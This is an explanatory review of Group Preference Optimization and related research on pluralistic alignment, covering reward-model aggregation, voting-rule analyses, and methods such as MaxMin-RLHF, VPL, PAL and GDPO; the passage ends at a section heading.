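# Siyan Zhao's Group Preference Optimization and the debate on pluralistic alignment

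## October 2023: how Group Preference Optimization works and what it showed

Group Preference Optimization (GPO) is a method for predicting which answers a group of people prefers, based on a few answers the group has already given. It is meant to steer a language model towards the group's preferences without retraining the model. Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), at the University of California, Los Angeles, described the method in *Group Preference Optimization* and presented it at ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference. GPO is unrelated to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm with a similar name.

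A language model generates text by assigning probabilities to possible next words. Developers train it on a huge body of text and then adjust it so that people like its answers, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. From many such choices the developer fits a reward model, a second network that gives every answer A a number r(A), on the assumption that

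P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)).

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. If the two rewards are equal, A has an even chance of being preferred, and if A's reward is 2 points higher, its chance is about 88%. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high rewards. Developers usually use a single reward model for everybody, which averages away disagreement among people.

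Two survey datasets let researchers measure whose views came out of this process. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in Pew Research Center polls and the answers of 60 US demographic groups. They put the questions to nine language models and found that the views of all 60 groups were closer to those of the US public as a whole than any model's were. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, built GlobalOpinionQA from 2,556 questions in two cross-national surveys. The model they tested came closest to opinion in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

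Santurkar and colleagues found that naming a group in the prompt helped only modestly, and Durmus and colleagues found that it produced something closer to caricature. When they asked how a Russian would judge sex between unmarried adults, the model put 73.9% of its probability on "morally unacceptable", an answer that about 31% of Russian respondents had chosen. GPO instead starts from a sample of group members' actual answers.

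### From known answers to predicted ones

GPO leaves the base language model unchanged and adds a small, separate transformer, the same general type of network as the language model. It works on numbers rather than text. Zhao and colleagues first join each question to one of its possible answers, run the pair through the base model, and average the model's internal vectors over all the words. The result, which they call x, is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the question and answer together. They pair each x with y, the share of the group that chose that answer. A question with four options therefore yields four points, whose y values add up to 1. Every group answered the same survey, so the x values are the same for all groups and only the y values differ.

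In each training step, the program picks a training group at random and randomly splits its points into a context set and a target set. The transformer receives both x and y for the context points. For the target points it receives x, with a zero in place of y, and predicts the missing value. The program keeps all the options of one question in the same set, so the transformer cannot find an answer's share by subtracting the others from 1. A softmax function converts the transformer's raw scores for each question into shares that add up to 1. The program compares these with the group's real shares, adjusts the transformer's weights, and picks another group.

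This is meta-learning: training on many small tasks so that a network learns to adapt quickly to a new one. In symbols, for a group g with n points of which m are context, the objective is

L(θ) = E over g and m of [ Σ (i = m+1 to n) log p_θ(y_i | x_1 … x_n, y_1 … y_m) ].

θ stands for the transformer's weights, and E for the average over random choices of group and context size. Each term in the sum is the log of the probability the transformer gives to the true preference y_i, given all the embeddings and the m known preferences. Training increases this sum. Adding a separate term for each target amounts to assuming that the targets are independent given the context. That is a strong assumption about people's opinions, but Zhao and colleagues also tried versions that modelled the dependence and saw no noticeable improvement.

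Zhao and colleagues change the ordinary transformer in two ways to suit their data. Language models use positional encodings, signals that mark where each word stands, because word order carries meaning. Shuffling a group's survey answers should not change the prediction, since their order is arbitrary, so they drop the encodings. Without them, the transformer could no longer match each x to its own y, so they join each pair into a single input token.

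The second change concerns attention, the mechanism by which a transformer lets one input influence the processing of another. Context points attend to one another, but targets attend only to the context. This enforces the independence assumption, so no prediction depends on which other questions are in the batch. On what appears to be the country data, a standard transformer with positional encodings and sequential prediction scored 0.772 to 0.782 on the paper's 0-to-1 alignment measure, somewhat below GPO's 0.798 to 0.820.

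After training, the weights stay fixed. To serve a new group, a user supplies some of the group's known answers as context, and the transformer predicts the rest. The transformer is not given the group's name, and adding it lowered the scores in the paper's test.

GPO's predicted preference for an answer is a number, so it can serve as a reward. Zhao and colleagues propose several ways to use it on free text. In the simplest, known as best-of-n, the language model writes n candidate answers, GPO scores each one for the group, and the user sees the one with the highest score. If the group's data consists of comparisons between pairs of answers, GPO can judge every pair of candidates and pick the one that wins most often. A developer can also train the language model itself, using GPO's output as the reward in PPO, a standard algorithm for RLHF. Zhao and colleagues tested GPO only on predicting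 survey responses and left long answers to future work. *APPA* (2026) later used a similar group predictor in PPO training.

### The alignment score

To measure a prediction on OpinionQA, Zhao and colleagues took over a formula from Santurkar and colleagues. Many of the answers have a natural order, such as "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not much", "not at all", and a prediction that misses by one step should count as better than one that misses by three. The Wasserstein distance captures this. It is the smallest amount of probability, multiplied by the number of steps it has to travel, that turns one distribution into the other. Dividing by the largest possible distance (N − 1 for N options) and subtracting from 1 gives the score for a question:

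score = 1 − distance / (N − 1).

The alignment score is the average over all questions.

Suppose a group splits (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) over three ordered options and the prediction is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). Moving 0.1 of the prediction from the second option to the first makes the two equal, so the distance is 0.1 and the score is 1 − 0.1/2 = 0.95. A uniform guess of one third each, which uses no information about the group, has a distance of 0.3 and still scores 0.85. A prediction that puts everything on the first option scores lower, at 0.65, even though that option is the group's favourite.

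Scores on real data are compressed in the same way. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, measured normalised distances for the 22 OpinionQA groups that GPO also used. A uniform guess scored 0.178. Fresh samples of the human respondents differed from the originals by 0.031, which is about as close as any method can be expected to get. The useful range of the alignment score is therefore roughly 0.82 to 0.97. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) reports relative changes for this reason.

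The distance also treats every step between neighbouring options as equally long, and *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the categories may not be evenly spaced. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) notes that it is still a standard measure in this field. For GlobalOpinionQA, where the options often have no order, Zhao and colleagues instead used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which ignores order when comparing two distributions. Scores on the two datasets are therefore not comparable.

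### The experiments

For the main tests, Zhao and colleagues used 22 US groups with 500 contentious questions from OpinionQA, and 14 countries with 2,554 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They trained on 40%, 60% or 80% of the groups and tested on the rest. The base models were Alpaca-7B, a small model tuned to follow instructions, and Llama2-13B-chat, which Meta had tuned on over a million human preferences. With Alpaca, each method received 15 context examples from the test group, and with Llama2 it received 20.

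The simplest baselines were a uniform guess and the base model's own answers. Alpaca did about as well as the uniform guess on the US data, and Llama2 did worse on both datasets. Zhao and colleagues suspect that safety training pushes Llama2 towards the least harmful option. The scoring method probably adds to the effect, since it penalizes any model that concentrates its probability on one answer. Naming the group in the prompt helped somewhat. Listing the group's known answers in the prompt gave worse results than giving no information, perhaps because the format was so unlike the models' training text. Both are small models from 2023, so their trouble with such prompts is weak evidence about larger or later ones.

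Other baselines changed the language model's weights. Fine-tuning a separate copy for each group worked better than prompting. Training a separate reward model for each group did worse than the fine-tuned copies, and Zhao and colleagues attributed this to overfitting on so few examples. The strongest baseline was in-context fine-tuning. Like GPO, it uses training groups, context and targets, but it trains the language model itself to read the examples as text.

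GPO scored highest in every comparison. On the US groups, it scored 7.1% higher than in-context fine-tuning, averaged over both base models and the three splits. On the countries, it led the next-best method by 8.4%. In-context fine-tuning also needed about 4.7 times as much training time as GPO on the same graphics card. With Alpaca, GPO's score on the US data rose from 0.920 to 0.926 and then 0.946 as the share of training groups increased.

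GPO's 7.1% lead is substantial because the scores are close to the maximum of 1. If the figure is a relative gain and GPO averaged about 0.93, then the runner-up averaged about 0.87, and GPO cut the remaining error from 0.13 to 0.07, or by nearly half. The embedding method also mattered. GPO's score dropped from 0.946 to 0.903 when Zhao and colleagues used only the last word's embedding instead of averaging over all words.

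Zhao and colleagues also treated single people as groups of one. From each of 15 surveys on different topics, they drew 100 participants with 30 answers each. They trained GPO on 40% of the people, then gave it 12 answers from each of the others and had it predict the remaining 18. Because each person picks one option per question, they measured the share of correct predictions. GPO beat the other methods across the 15 topics. Fine-tuning a model or fitting a reward model for each person took so much computation that they ran those two comparisons only on the survey about guns.

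### How new were the test groups?

Although the test groups were held out of training, many of their members in the US data also belonged to training groups. The 22 groups come from eight attributes, including region, sex, party, ideology, race and religion, so the same respondent can count as a man, a Southerner, a Protestant, a conservative and a Republican. If Republicans are in the test set and conservatives in the training set, the "unseen" group consists largely of people whose answers were already used to train the transformer. Countries do not overlap in this way, so the 8.4% lead on the country data is the cleaner result, although with 80% of the 14 countries used for training, only about three remain for testing.

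Zhao and colleagues say that the test groups are unseen during training, but they never say this of the test questions. They define a group's dataset as covering all the questions in the survey, and the training procedure draws context and targets from the whole dataset. The instructions they published with their code list the steps for caching embeddings and training GPO, but don't mention holding out questions. Later work is consistent with the reading that no questions were held out. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025), which uses GPO as a rival method, describes the training groups' "full preferences" as training data. *PluralLLM* (2025), which retrains GPO's predictor, splits the groups 60 to 40 and samples the questions at random.

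If no questions were held back from training, the transformer was trained on other groups' answers to the same questions it was tested on. It could then score well by roughly reproducing those answers, with small adjustments to fit the context. The obvious check is a baseline that copies the training groups' average answer to each question, but it is not among the seven baselines that Zhao and colleagues list.

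Zhao and colleagues do offer a counterexample to this concern. For a question about how worried people are about climate change, they print the true and predicted answer shares for six groups and argue that GPO adapts to each group rather than to the overall average. As a rough test, the last column below uses their percentages to give the score each group would get if the prediction were simply the average of the other five groups' true answers.

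| Group | Truly "very worried" | GPO's prediction | GPO's score | Score of the others' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College graduates | 45.4% | 44.7% | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Less than high school | 39.9% | 37.8% | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Hindu | 65.5% | 77.1% | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Jewish | 48.0% | 26.2% | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Liberal | 68.6% | 50.3% | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Asian | 55.4% | 52.3% | 0.96 | 0.98 |

GPO averages 0.93 and the copied average 0.92, while a uniform guess would get 0.74. One question is weak evidence, and the five groups were picked for a figure and are not the real training set. But most of GPO's improvement over a uniform guess can evidently be achieved with no information about the target group. *Prompts to Proxies* (2025), which imitates survey populations with a weighted ensemble of language models, reports a similar result. In one of its set-ups, weights fitted to each subgroup gave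 an error of 0.0088, against 0.0092 for weights fitted to the whole population.

Some of the evidence favours real adaptation. Zhao and colleagues varied the number of context examples for Nigeria and saw GPO's score improve with fewer than ten, which would not happen if the transformer ignored the context. The groups also often disagree on the 500 US questions, which should lower the score of a model that only copied their average answer. In-context fine-tuning used the same training groups as GPO, so extra data cannot explain GPO's lead over it. The comparison with the per-group methods is less even, because those methods learned only from the 15 or 20 examples.

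How much this matters depends on the use. When GPO fills in a new group's missing answers to an existing survey, it can legitimately use what other groups said, much as film-recommendation services use other viewers' ratings. But a chatbot writes new answers that no group has rated, so GPO would have to generalise to them from their embeddings alone. The experiments on shared questions do not test that ability.

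### Limits that the authors state

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge several limits. All their data are in English, including the answers from countries where most people speak another language, and they expect this to affect the results. Surveys may not represent everyone in a group. The multiple-choice format made evaluation easy, but language models mostly write long answers. Zhao and colleagues say researchers still need to work out how a group should express its preferences for long answers and how to score the results. They add that fitting a model to a group may make it less helpful or less harmless, especially where the group's preferences conflict with those aims.

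Zhao and colleagues also trained the transformer from scratch. They suggest that starting from a pretrained language model might give GPO more knowledge of the world and help it with unfamiliar examples.

Santurkar and colleagues had offered OpinionQA as a probe to find whom a model misrepresents. They warned against treating it as a benchmark to optimise indiscriminately, since a model that perfectly matches a group's opinions will also match its prejudices. GPO trains on those opinions directly. Durmus and colleagues noted that their own country averages hide a great deal of variation within each country, and a method that predicts such averages hides it too.

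## 2023 and 2024: the case against a single reward, and the roadmap to pluralistic alignment

GPO is one of several attempts to do without the single reward model of standard RLHF. A single reward model can favour an answer that people value less on average. Suppose 60% of people value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while the other 40% value B at 10 and A at 0. Everyone picks the answer they value more, so A wins 60% of comparisons. To reproduce that figure, the reward model must score A higher than B by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. A language model that only maximises reward will then always answer A, even though A's mean value is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and B's is 0.4 × 10 = 4.

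Developers usually soften this effect by penalising the language model for drifting from its earlier behaviour. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the standard formula, in which training multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward / penalty weight) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the model starts with equal probabilities and the penalty weight is 1, it answers A 60% of the time, which matches the human split. With a weight of 0.1, the same modest gap in reward makes it answer A 98% of the time, nearly eliminating an answer that 40% of people want.

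### Reward fitting as a voting rule

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what happens in general. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is. They proved that standard reward fitting then ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule named after the 18th-century Frenchman Jean-Charles de Borda. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of winning against the other answers:

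Borda(a) = average over b of P(a preferred to b).

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give every answer any score. At the best fit, the reward model's predicted average win rate for each answer must equal the real one. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking answers by reward gives the same order as ranking them by real average win rate. Halpern and colleagues trace versions of this result back to 1929.

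The Borda count matches the majority preference when there are two answers, but can contradict it when there are three. Suppose we add to the example an answer C, a clumsier version of B that everyone likes less than B. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others, so its count is 0.6. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, so its count is 0.7. The reward model now ranks B first, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Halpern and colleagues consider this sensitivity to near-copies a particular problem for language models, which can phrase the same answer in many ways.

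The rule also rewards dishonesty. If A's supporters falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's count falls to 0.4 and C's rises to 0.5, so A comes first again. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that no reward-fitting objective is neutral between values, because each one amounts to a rule for collective decisions.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm with a hypothetical college-admissions chatbot. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on all users' pooled choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This spares most users a small inconvenience but deprives poorer students of information they need to afford college.

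Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that pooling ranks answers by mean value when the disagreement behaves like random noise of the same kind around every answer. But it fails in cases like the worked example, where some people care far more than others. No way of fitting the reward can fix this in general, because comparisons don't record how much people care. If the 40% valued B at 1 instead of 10, they would make the same choices, but A would have the higher mean value. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving more weight to strong preferences can mean catering to the people with the most extreme views.

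Their proposal, distributional preference learning (DPL), replaces the single score with a range of scores. In one version, the reward model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer, and they fit it with

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μa − μb) / √(σa² + σb²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large σ is a sign that something missing from the data, such as differences among annotators, affects how people judge the answer. A developer can then look into the disagreement, or train the language model to avoid answers that some people might judge very badly.

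They tested DPL on a dataset in which annotators had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The test used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. A DPL model did so for 13.4% when each answer was rated by the bottom 1% of its predicted scores, and its accuracy on helpfulness was only slightly lower, at 66.2% against 68.2%. With the DPL model's ordinary predictions, the figure was 32.1%, worse than the ordinary reward model's, so the improvement came from rating answers by their lowest predicted scores. The hidden context in this experiment was the labelling instruction, so the result is only indirect evidence about people with different values. A DPL model can also show that people disagree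 about an answer without showing who holds which view.

### A reward for each group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, started from the groups themselves. They assume a population made up of groups with different preferences, and show that a single reward model learns the average of these preferences, weighted by each group's share of the feedback. Their "impossibility result" concerns the gap between the reward a group could get from a language model trained for it alone and the reward it gets from the shared model:

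gap ≥ c × ε(1 − η).

Here η is the group's share of the feedback, ε measures how much its choices differ from those of the other groups, and c combines technical constants. The gap is therefore largest for small groups with unusual preferences.

"Impossibility" is a strong word for this result, because any single language model that serves groups with different preferences will leave such a gap for at least one of them, however many reward models its developer uses. The theorem is more useful as an account of which groups lose out when preferences are pooled.

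Chakraborty and colleagues find groups of annotators without asking who they are, by fitting several reward models at once. Their algorithm assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, refits each model on its own annotators, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. They then train one language model on all the rewards. At each step, they find the group with the lowest expected reward and adjust the language model to raise it. This follows the egalitarian principle of making the worst-off group as well off as possible.

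In their larger experiment, GPT-4 simulated two groups of annotators with conflicting preferences. A single reward model predicted one group's choices with 70.4% accuracy when the groups were equal in size, 48.8% when the other group was twice as large, and 42% when it was ten times as large, which is worse than guessing. Accuracy for the other group stayed between 67% and 73%.

They also compared the trained language models with the original 7-billion-parameter model. The max-min model won 57.5% of comparisons by the majority's standards and 60% by the minority's. The model trained on a single reward from the 10-to-1 data won 55.1% and 45.1%. Helping the minority did the majority little harm here, but the tests used only 50 prompts, and GPT-4 served as both judge and simulated annotator, so it is unclear how real groups would fare.

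### Several rewards still need a rule

A system must sometimes settle on one answer, such as a default reply to a user it knows nothing about. Separate rewards preserve the disagreement up to that point, but a developer still has to decide how much each should count. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that learning several rewards does not by itself produce one model that respects everyone, which is why they add the max-min rule. Other rules lead to very different behaviour. The table applies four of them to the two-answer example, assuming a model may vary its answer from one conversation to the next.

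| Rule | How often it answers A / B | Average value to the 60% | Average value to the 40% | Mean value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the pooled reward | 100% / 0% | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Maximise mean value | 0% / 100% | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Help the worst-off group | 91% / 9% | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Match the population's shares | 60% / 40% | 0.6 | 4 | 1.96 |

The max-min rule gives the minority its answer only 9% of the time, because the minority values B so highly that even a few B answers give it a large reward. If the minority valued B at 1, the same rule would split the answers evenly. The result depends on putting both groups' values on a common scale, which comparisons alone don't provide.

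In their survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) accept that combining preferences can be useful when a system has to act. They treat weighting by population, equal weighting, consensus and max-min as different moral priorities that developers should state openly. One problem with equal weighting is that splitting one viewpoint into two increases its influence, even if nobody's opinion has changed.

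In their June 2026 survey, Halpern and colleagues credit the Borda count with favouring broadly accepted answers over polarising ones. The usual criticism is that such answers tend to be bland. They also show that real reward models can perform worse than the idealised theorem suggests. Because a real model scores all answers with one set of parameters, it can rank one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the other.

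Researchers now also measure how much mean value a rule can lose. They divide the best achievable mean value by the rule's. In the example, always answering A gives 4/0.6, or about 6.7. A rule's distortion is the largest such ratio consistent with the comparisons. Halpern and colleagues report that when η is large, choosing the Borda winner has a distortion of at least about η and at most a multiple of η². Here η is how sharply people's choices respond to differences in value. Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model whose answers would win at least half the time against any rival model's. Its distortion is about η/2, and no rule can do better with one anonymous comparison per person. In the example, it would still always answer A, since a majority prefers A.

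Collecting more comparisons from each person would help more than finding a better rule. According to Halpern and colleagues, researchers with only one comparison per person can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one split evenly between people who strongly prefer each. With two comparisons per person, and under fairly mild assumptions, they can work out the mix of preferences in the population and then apply whatever rule they choose.

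### Three meanings of pluralism

If averaging is the wrong target, developers need another one. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, defined three:

- **Overton pluralism:** the model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable.
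- **Steerable pluralism:** when asked to reflect a particular value, school of thought or group, the model gives answers that are faithful to it.
- **Distributional pluralism:** the model is as likely to give each answer as a stated population is.

In the running example, an Overton-pluralistic model would explain both A and B. A steerable model would answer B when asked to speak for the 40%. A distributionally pluralistic model would answer A in 60% of conversations and B in 40%.

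Sorensen and colleagues say that a single model may not be able to satisfy all three definitions. Overton pluralism requires someone to decide which answers are reasonable, and a careless choice gives fringe claims undue weight. Steerable pluralism requires someone to decide which views a model may adopt on request, and broad group labels encourage stereotypes. Under distributional pluralism, a model that matches a population will repeat the population's harmful opinions as often as they occur, and a general-purpose chatbot has no obvious population to match. Distributional pluralism therefore suits simulated surveys better than customer support, where people expect consistent answers.

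They also proposed three kinds of benchmark. A multi-objective benchmark reports scores for goals such as helpfulness and harmlessness separately. A trade-off steerable benchmark tests whether a model can shift between different weightings of those goals. The third, a jury-pluralistic benchmark, addresses the question of how to combine people's preferences. Its designer picks a jury, estimates how much each juror i would value an answer (jᵢ), and combines the n values with an explicit welfare function such as

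w = ( (1/n) Σ jᵢ^(1−α) )^(1/(1−α)).

Setting α to 0 gives the ordinary mean, and setting it to 1 gives the geometric mean. As α grows, low values count for more, and in the limit only the worst-off juror matters. For the average values in the table above, α = 0 favours always answering B, α = 1 favours the 60/40 split, and infinite α favours the 91/9 split. The benchmark thus expresses the moral choice as a number, but someone still has to choose that number. Sorensen and colleagues also note that estimating each juror's values may take a lot of data, and that different jurors' values may not be comparable.

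### Did alignment training reduce pluralism?

Sorensen and colleagues suspected that standard alignment training was making models less distributionally pluralistic. They reasoned that a model trained to predict text learns to give each answer roughly as often as it occurs in the data, whereas training on rewards gives it no incentive to do so. They compared models before and after alignment on GlobalOpinionQA, measuring the Jensen-Shannon distance between the distribution of a model's answers and that of people in a given country, where 0 means the two are identical.

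After alignment, the distance from US answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for Llama 2 13B and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B. The distance from Japanese answers rose from 0.40 to 0.55 for Llama and from 0.33 to 0.51 for Gemma. The American and Japanese answers were 0.26 apart, so both models were further from each country than the countries were from each other even before alignment, and about twice as far after it.

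The effect varied a lot. GPT-3's distance from US answers rose only from 0.40 to 0.42, and on a personality questionnaire its aligned version was closer to people than the original. Sorensen and colleagues advise caution about GPT-3 because they couldn't confirm how OpenAI had trained the two versions. The first Llama model's distance rose from 0.38 to 0.41 after one kind of further training and to 0.52 after another, which suggests the details of the training matter.

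These figures describe models from 2023 and early 2024, so they are weak evidence about the size of the effect in current ones. The concern has persisted, and Halpern and colleagues discuss it as "preference collapse". As developers optimise harder against a reward, a model concentrates on a few high-scoring answers, even if the reward would support a wider range. The same thing happens in the worked example when the penalty weight falls from 1 to 0.1.

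### Where GPO fits

Sorensen and colleagues cite GPO under steerable pluralism. When they discuss distributional pluralism, they write that they know of no alignment procedure that explicitly improves a model's match to a population's answers. Yet Zhao and colleagues trained and scored GPO's predictor on this kind of match.

Both labels make sense, because they apply to different parts of the method. GPO's predictions are distributional, but the base language model's distribution doesn't change. What users see depends on how a developer applies the predictions. Suppose GPO correctly predicts that a group is split 60/40 between A and B. If the developer uses best-of-n, every member of the group gets A. The system is steerable between groups, but within the group it ignores the minority, as a single reward model does. To make it distributionally pluralistic, the developer would have to sample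 answers in proportion to GPO's predictions. GPO's inputs record how many people chose each answer but not how much they cared.

GPO also does not specify what to do when several groups share one system. It predicts each group's preferences separately, so a developer could feed the predictions into any of the rules in the table above. It could therefore be part of a jury-pluralistic system, where estimating preferences from little data is one of the main difficulties.

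In addition to the three definitions of pluralism, Wu and Bodhwani also ask whose judgments count as the standard of success. The standard could come from a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup. The choice matters because errors for different groups can cancel out in the overall average. In their example, two equally large groups choose an option 80% and 20% of the time, and a model predicts 20% and 80%. The model matches the overall figure of 50% but is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

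They collected 70 works available by 14 October 2026. Of these, 29 stated a clear objective and tested it against a clearly defined set of people. Some works count in more than one cell, giving 38 entries:

| Objective | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

GPO is in none of these cells. Wu and Bodhwani mention it in their text, among methods that learn from group-specific feedback, but leave it out of their full list of 70 works without giving a reason. It seems to qualify by their own criteria. Its tests on US groups and on countries would put it in the distributional row under both headings, and it arguably also belongs in the steerable row, where they place the original OpinionQA study. The omission is probably a gap in the collection and not a judgment on the method, since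 they describe their list as non-exhaustive and did not have a second person check the coding independently.

Wu and Bodhwani's advice on evaluation does apply to GPO. They recommend reporting how a method treats rare answers as well as any average score, because a small overall error can hide a missing view. Suppose a subgroup splits 70%, 20% and 10% over three answers, and a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The prediction leaves out a view that one person in ten holds, yet if the answers are on an ordered scale, GPO's alignment score would be 0.95.

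They also see little evidence so far that pluralistic methods improve outcomes for actual users. Citing *A Roadmap to Impactful Pluralistic Alignment Research*, a July 2026 position paper by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, they call for studies of whether people can find minority views, steer a system predictably, feel represented by it and make better decisions. GPO's original experiments tested none of these.

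## 2024 to 2026: rival reward models, extensions of GPO and direct comparisons

GPO uses the share of a group that chose each survey answer. Companies that run chatbots usually have records of individual users choosing the better of two long answers instead. Variational Preference Learning (VPL, 2024) and PAL (2024) learn from such choices one user at a time. Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO, 2024) deals with groups, as GPO does, but changes the language model itself.

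### Hidden vectors, prototypes and beliefs

VPL gives the reward model information about the user. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, write the chance that a user prefers answer A to answer B as

P(A preferred to B | z) = sigmoid(r(A, z) − r(B, z)).

Here z is a list of numbers that represents what makes this user's choices differ from other people's. A second network, the encoder, takes a few of the user's past choices and produces a range of likely values for z. Poddar and colleagues train the two networks together, without needing labels for the users. The training objective favours accurate predictions of each user's choices and penalises encoder outputs that differ from a fixed starting distribution. The width of the range also measures the model's uncertainty about a user, so a system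 can ask the questions that would narrow it fastest.

Poddar and colleagues report that VPL outperformed existing methods, including distributional preference learning, by 10% to 25% at predicting rewards on language data. Comparisons only show differences between rewards, so one user's rewards can be far larger than another's and dominate later training. The researchers therefore keep the rewards within bounds, which makes training more stable.

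VPL can also fail to personalise at all. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that when preference data are sparse and the reward network is very flexible, the network may ignore z and fall back to a single reward for everyone. If the network can fit the choices tolerably well without z, the penalty on the encoder encourages this, because the penalty is zero when z stays at its starting distribution. As a remedy, they invent an annotator who makes the opposite choices to a real one, and use the contrast to guide the encoder.

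PAL describes each user as a mixture of a few typical users. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, borrow the ideal-point model from psychology, in which answers have positions in a space and people prefer whichever answer is closer to their own ideal point. PAL learns K prototype points, p₁ to p_K, which all users share. It places user i at the weighted average

aᵢ = Σ (k = 1 to K) wᵢₖ pₖ,

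where the weights are never negative and add up to 1. Suppose one prototype, at position 0, likes brief answers and another, at position 1, likes detailed ones. A user with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 has an ideal point of 0.3, and so prefers an answer at 0.4 to one at 0.9.

For a new user, Chen and colleagues keep the prototypes fixed and fit only the weights. PAL therefore has few parameters to fit for each person, but it can't represent anyone whose tastes lie outside the range the prototypes span. Chen and colleagues also warn that annotators often work from rigid instructions, which removes much of the disagreement from the data before any method can learn it.

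GDPO addresses disagreement within a group, which best-of-n with GPO ignores. In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) wanted the language model itself to express a group's views in their real proportions. They started from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. When people disagree, their comparisons pull the model in opposite directions. In their experiments, the DPO-trained model kept favouring the rejected answer in comparisons that reflected minority views, and this got worse as training went on.

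GDPO splits the writing of an answer into two steps:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ over beliefs b of P(b | prompt) × P(answer | b, prompt).

A belief here is a degree of agreement with a position. The model first writes a marker for a belief and then an answer that fits it. One part of the training matches the probability of each marker to the actual share of the group that holds that belief. The other part applies DPO with the belief held fixed, so that the preferences of supporters and opponents no longer cancel out. A well-trained model would be distributionally pluralistic, in the terms of Sorensen and colleagues.

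Yao and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to turn GlobalOpinionQA questions into dialogues for the United States, Pakistan and South Africa. They also used Amazon film reviews, treating the rating as the belief. Ordinary DPO moved their models away from the target distribution, while GDPO moved them towards it. Both models were already dated and small, at 0.8 and 2.8 billion parameters. GDPO also requires beliefs that can be listed and counted in advance.

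| Method | Unit | What it needs from a newcomer | What adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPO | Group | Some known answer shares | Only the predictor's input |
| VPL | Person | A few choices | The inferred vector z |
| PAL | Person | A few choices | The person's weights |
| GDPO | Group | Belief shares and matching answers | The language model |

Few-Shot Preference Optimization, by Singh and colleagues (2025), applies meta-learning to individual users. According to *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, it fits a personalised model to a few of a user's choices and includes a step that generates a description of the user. Singh and colleagues found that training on synthetic data helped the model generalise to real people.

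### Training GPO's predictor without pooling data

Mahmoud Srewa, Tianyu Zhao and Salma Elmalaki, at the University of California, Irvine, have built on GPO in three papers. *PluralLLM* (March 2025) is for groups that don't want to hand over their data. It uses federated learning, in which each group trains its own copy of GPO's transformer and sends only the updated weights to a central server. The server averages the weights, counting those from larger datasets more heavily, and sends the result back for another round of training.

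The federated predictor scored about 4% higher than a centrally trained one on groups held out of training. The paper also reports 46% faster convergence, but that figure comes from comparing 634 federated rounds with 1,180 central epochs (passes through the training groups). Each round contains six local epochs, so every group trained for about 3,800 epochs, more than three times as many as in central training. The extra training may explain part of the higher score.

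To measure fairness, the three researchers used

fairness index = 1 / (1 + (σ/μ)²),

where μ is the mean of the groups' alignment scores and σ is their standard deviation. Both versions came out close to 1. The index is forgiving, though. If one group scores 0.9 and another 0.7, it is still 0.985, and if every group is served equally badly, it is exactly 1.

The privacy protection is also limited. The server never sees a group's answers, but someone in the group still has to collect them from its members. The paper acknowledges that attackers may be able to infer sensitive information from the shared weights.

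### Using the predictors as rewards

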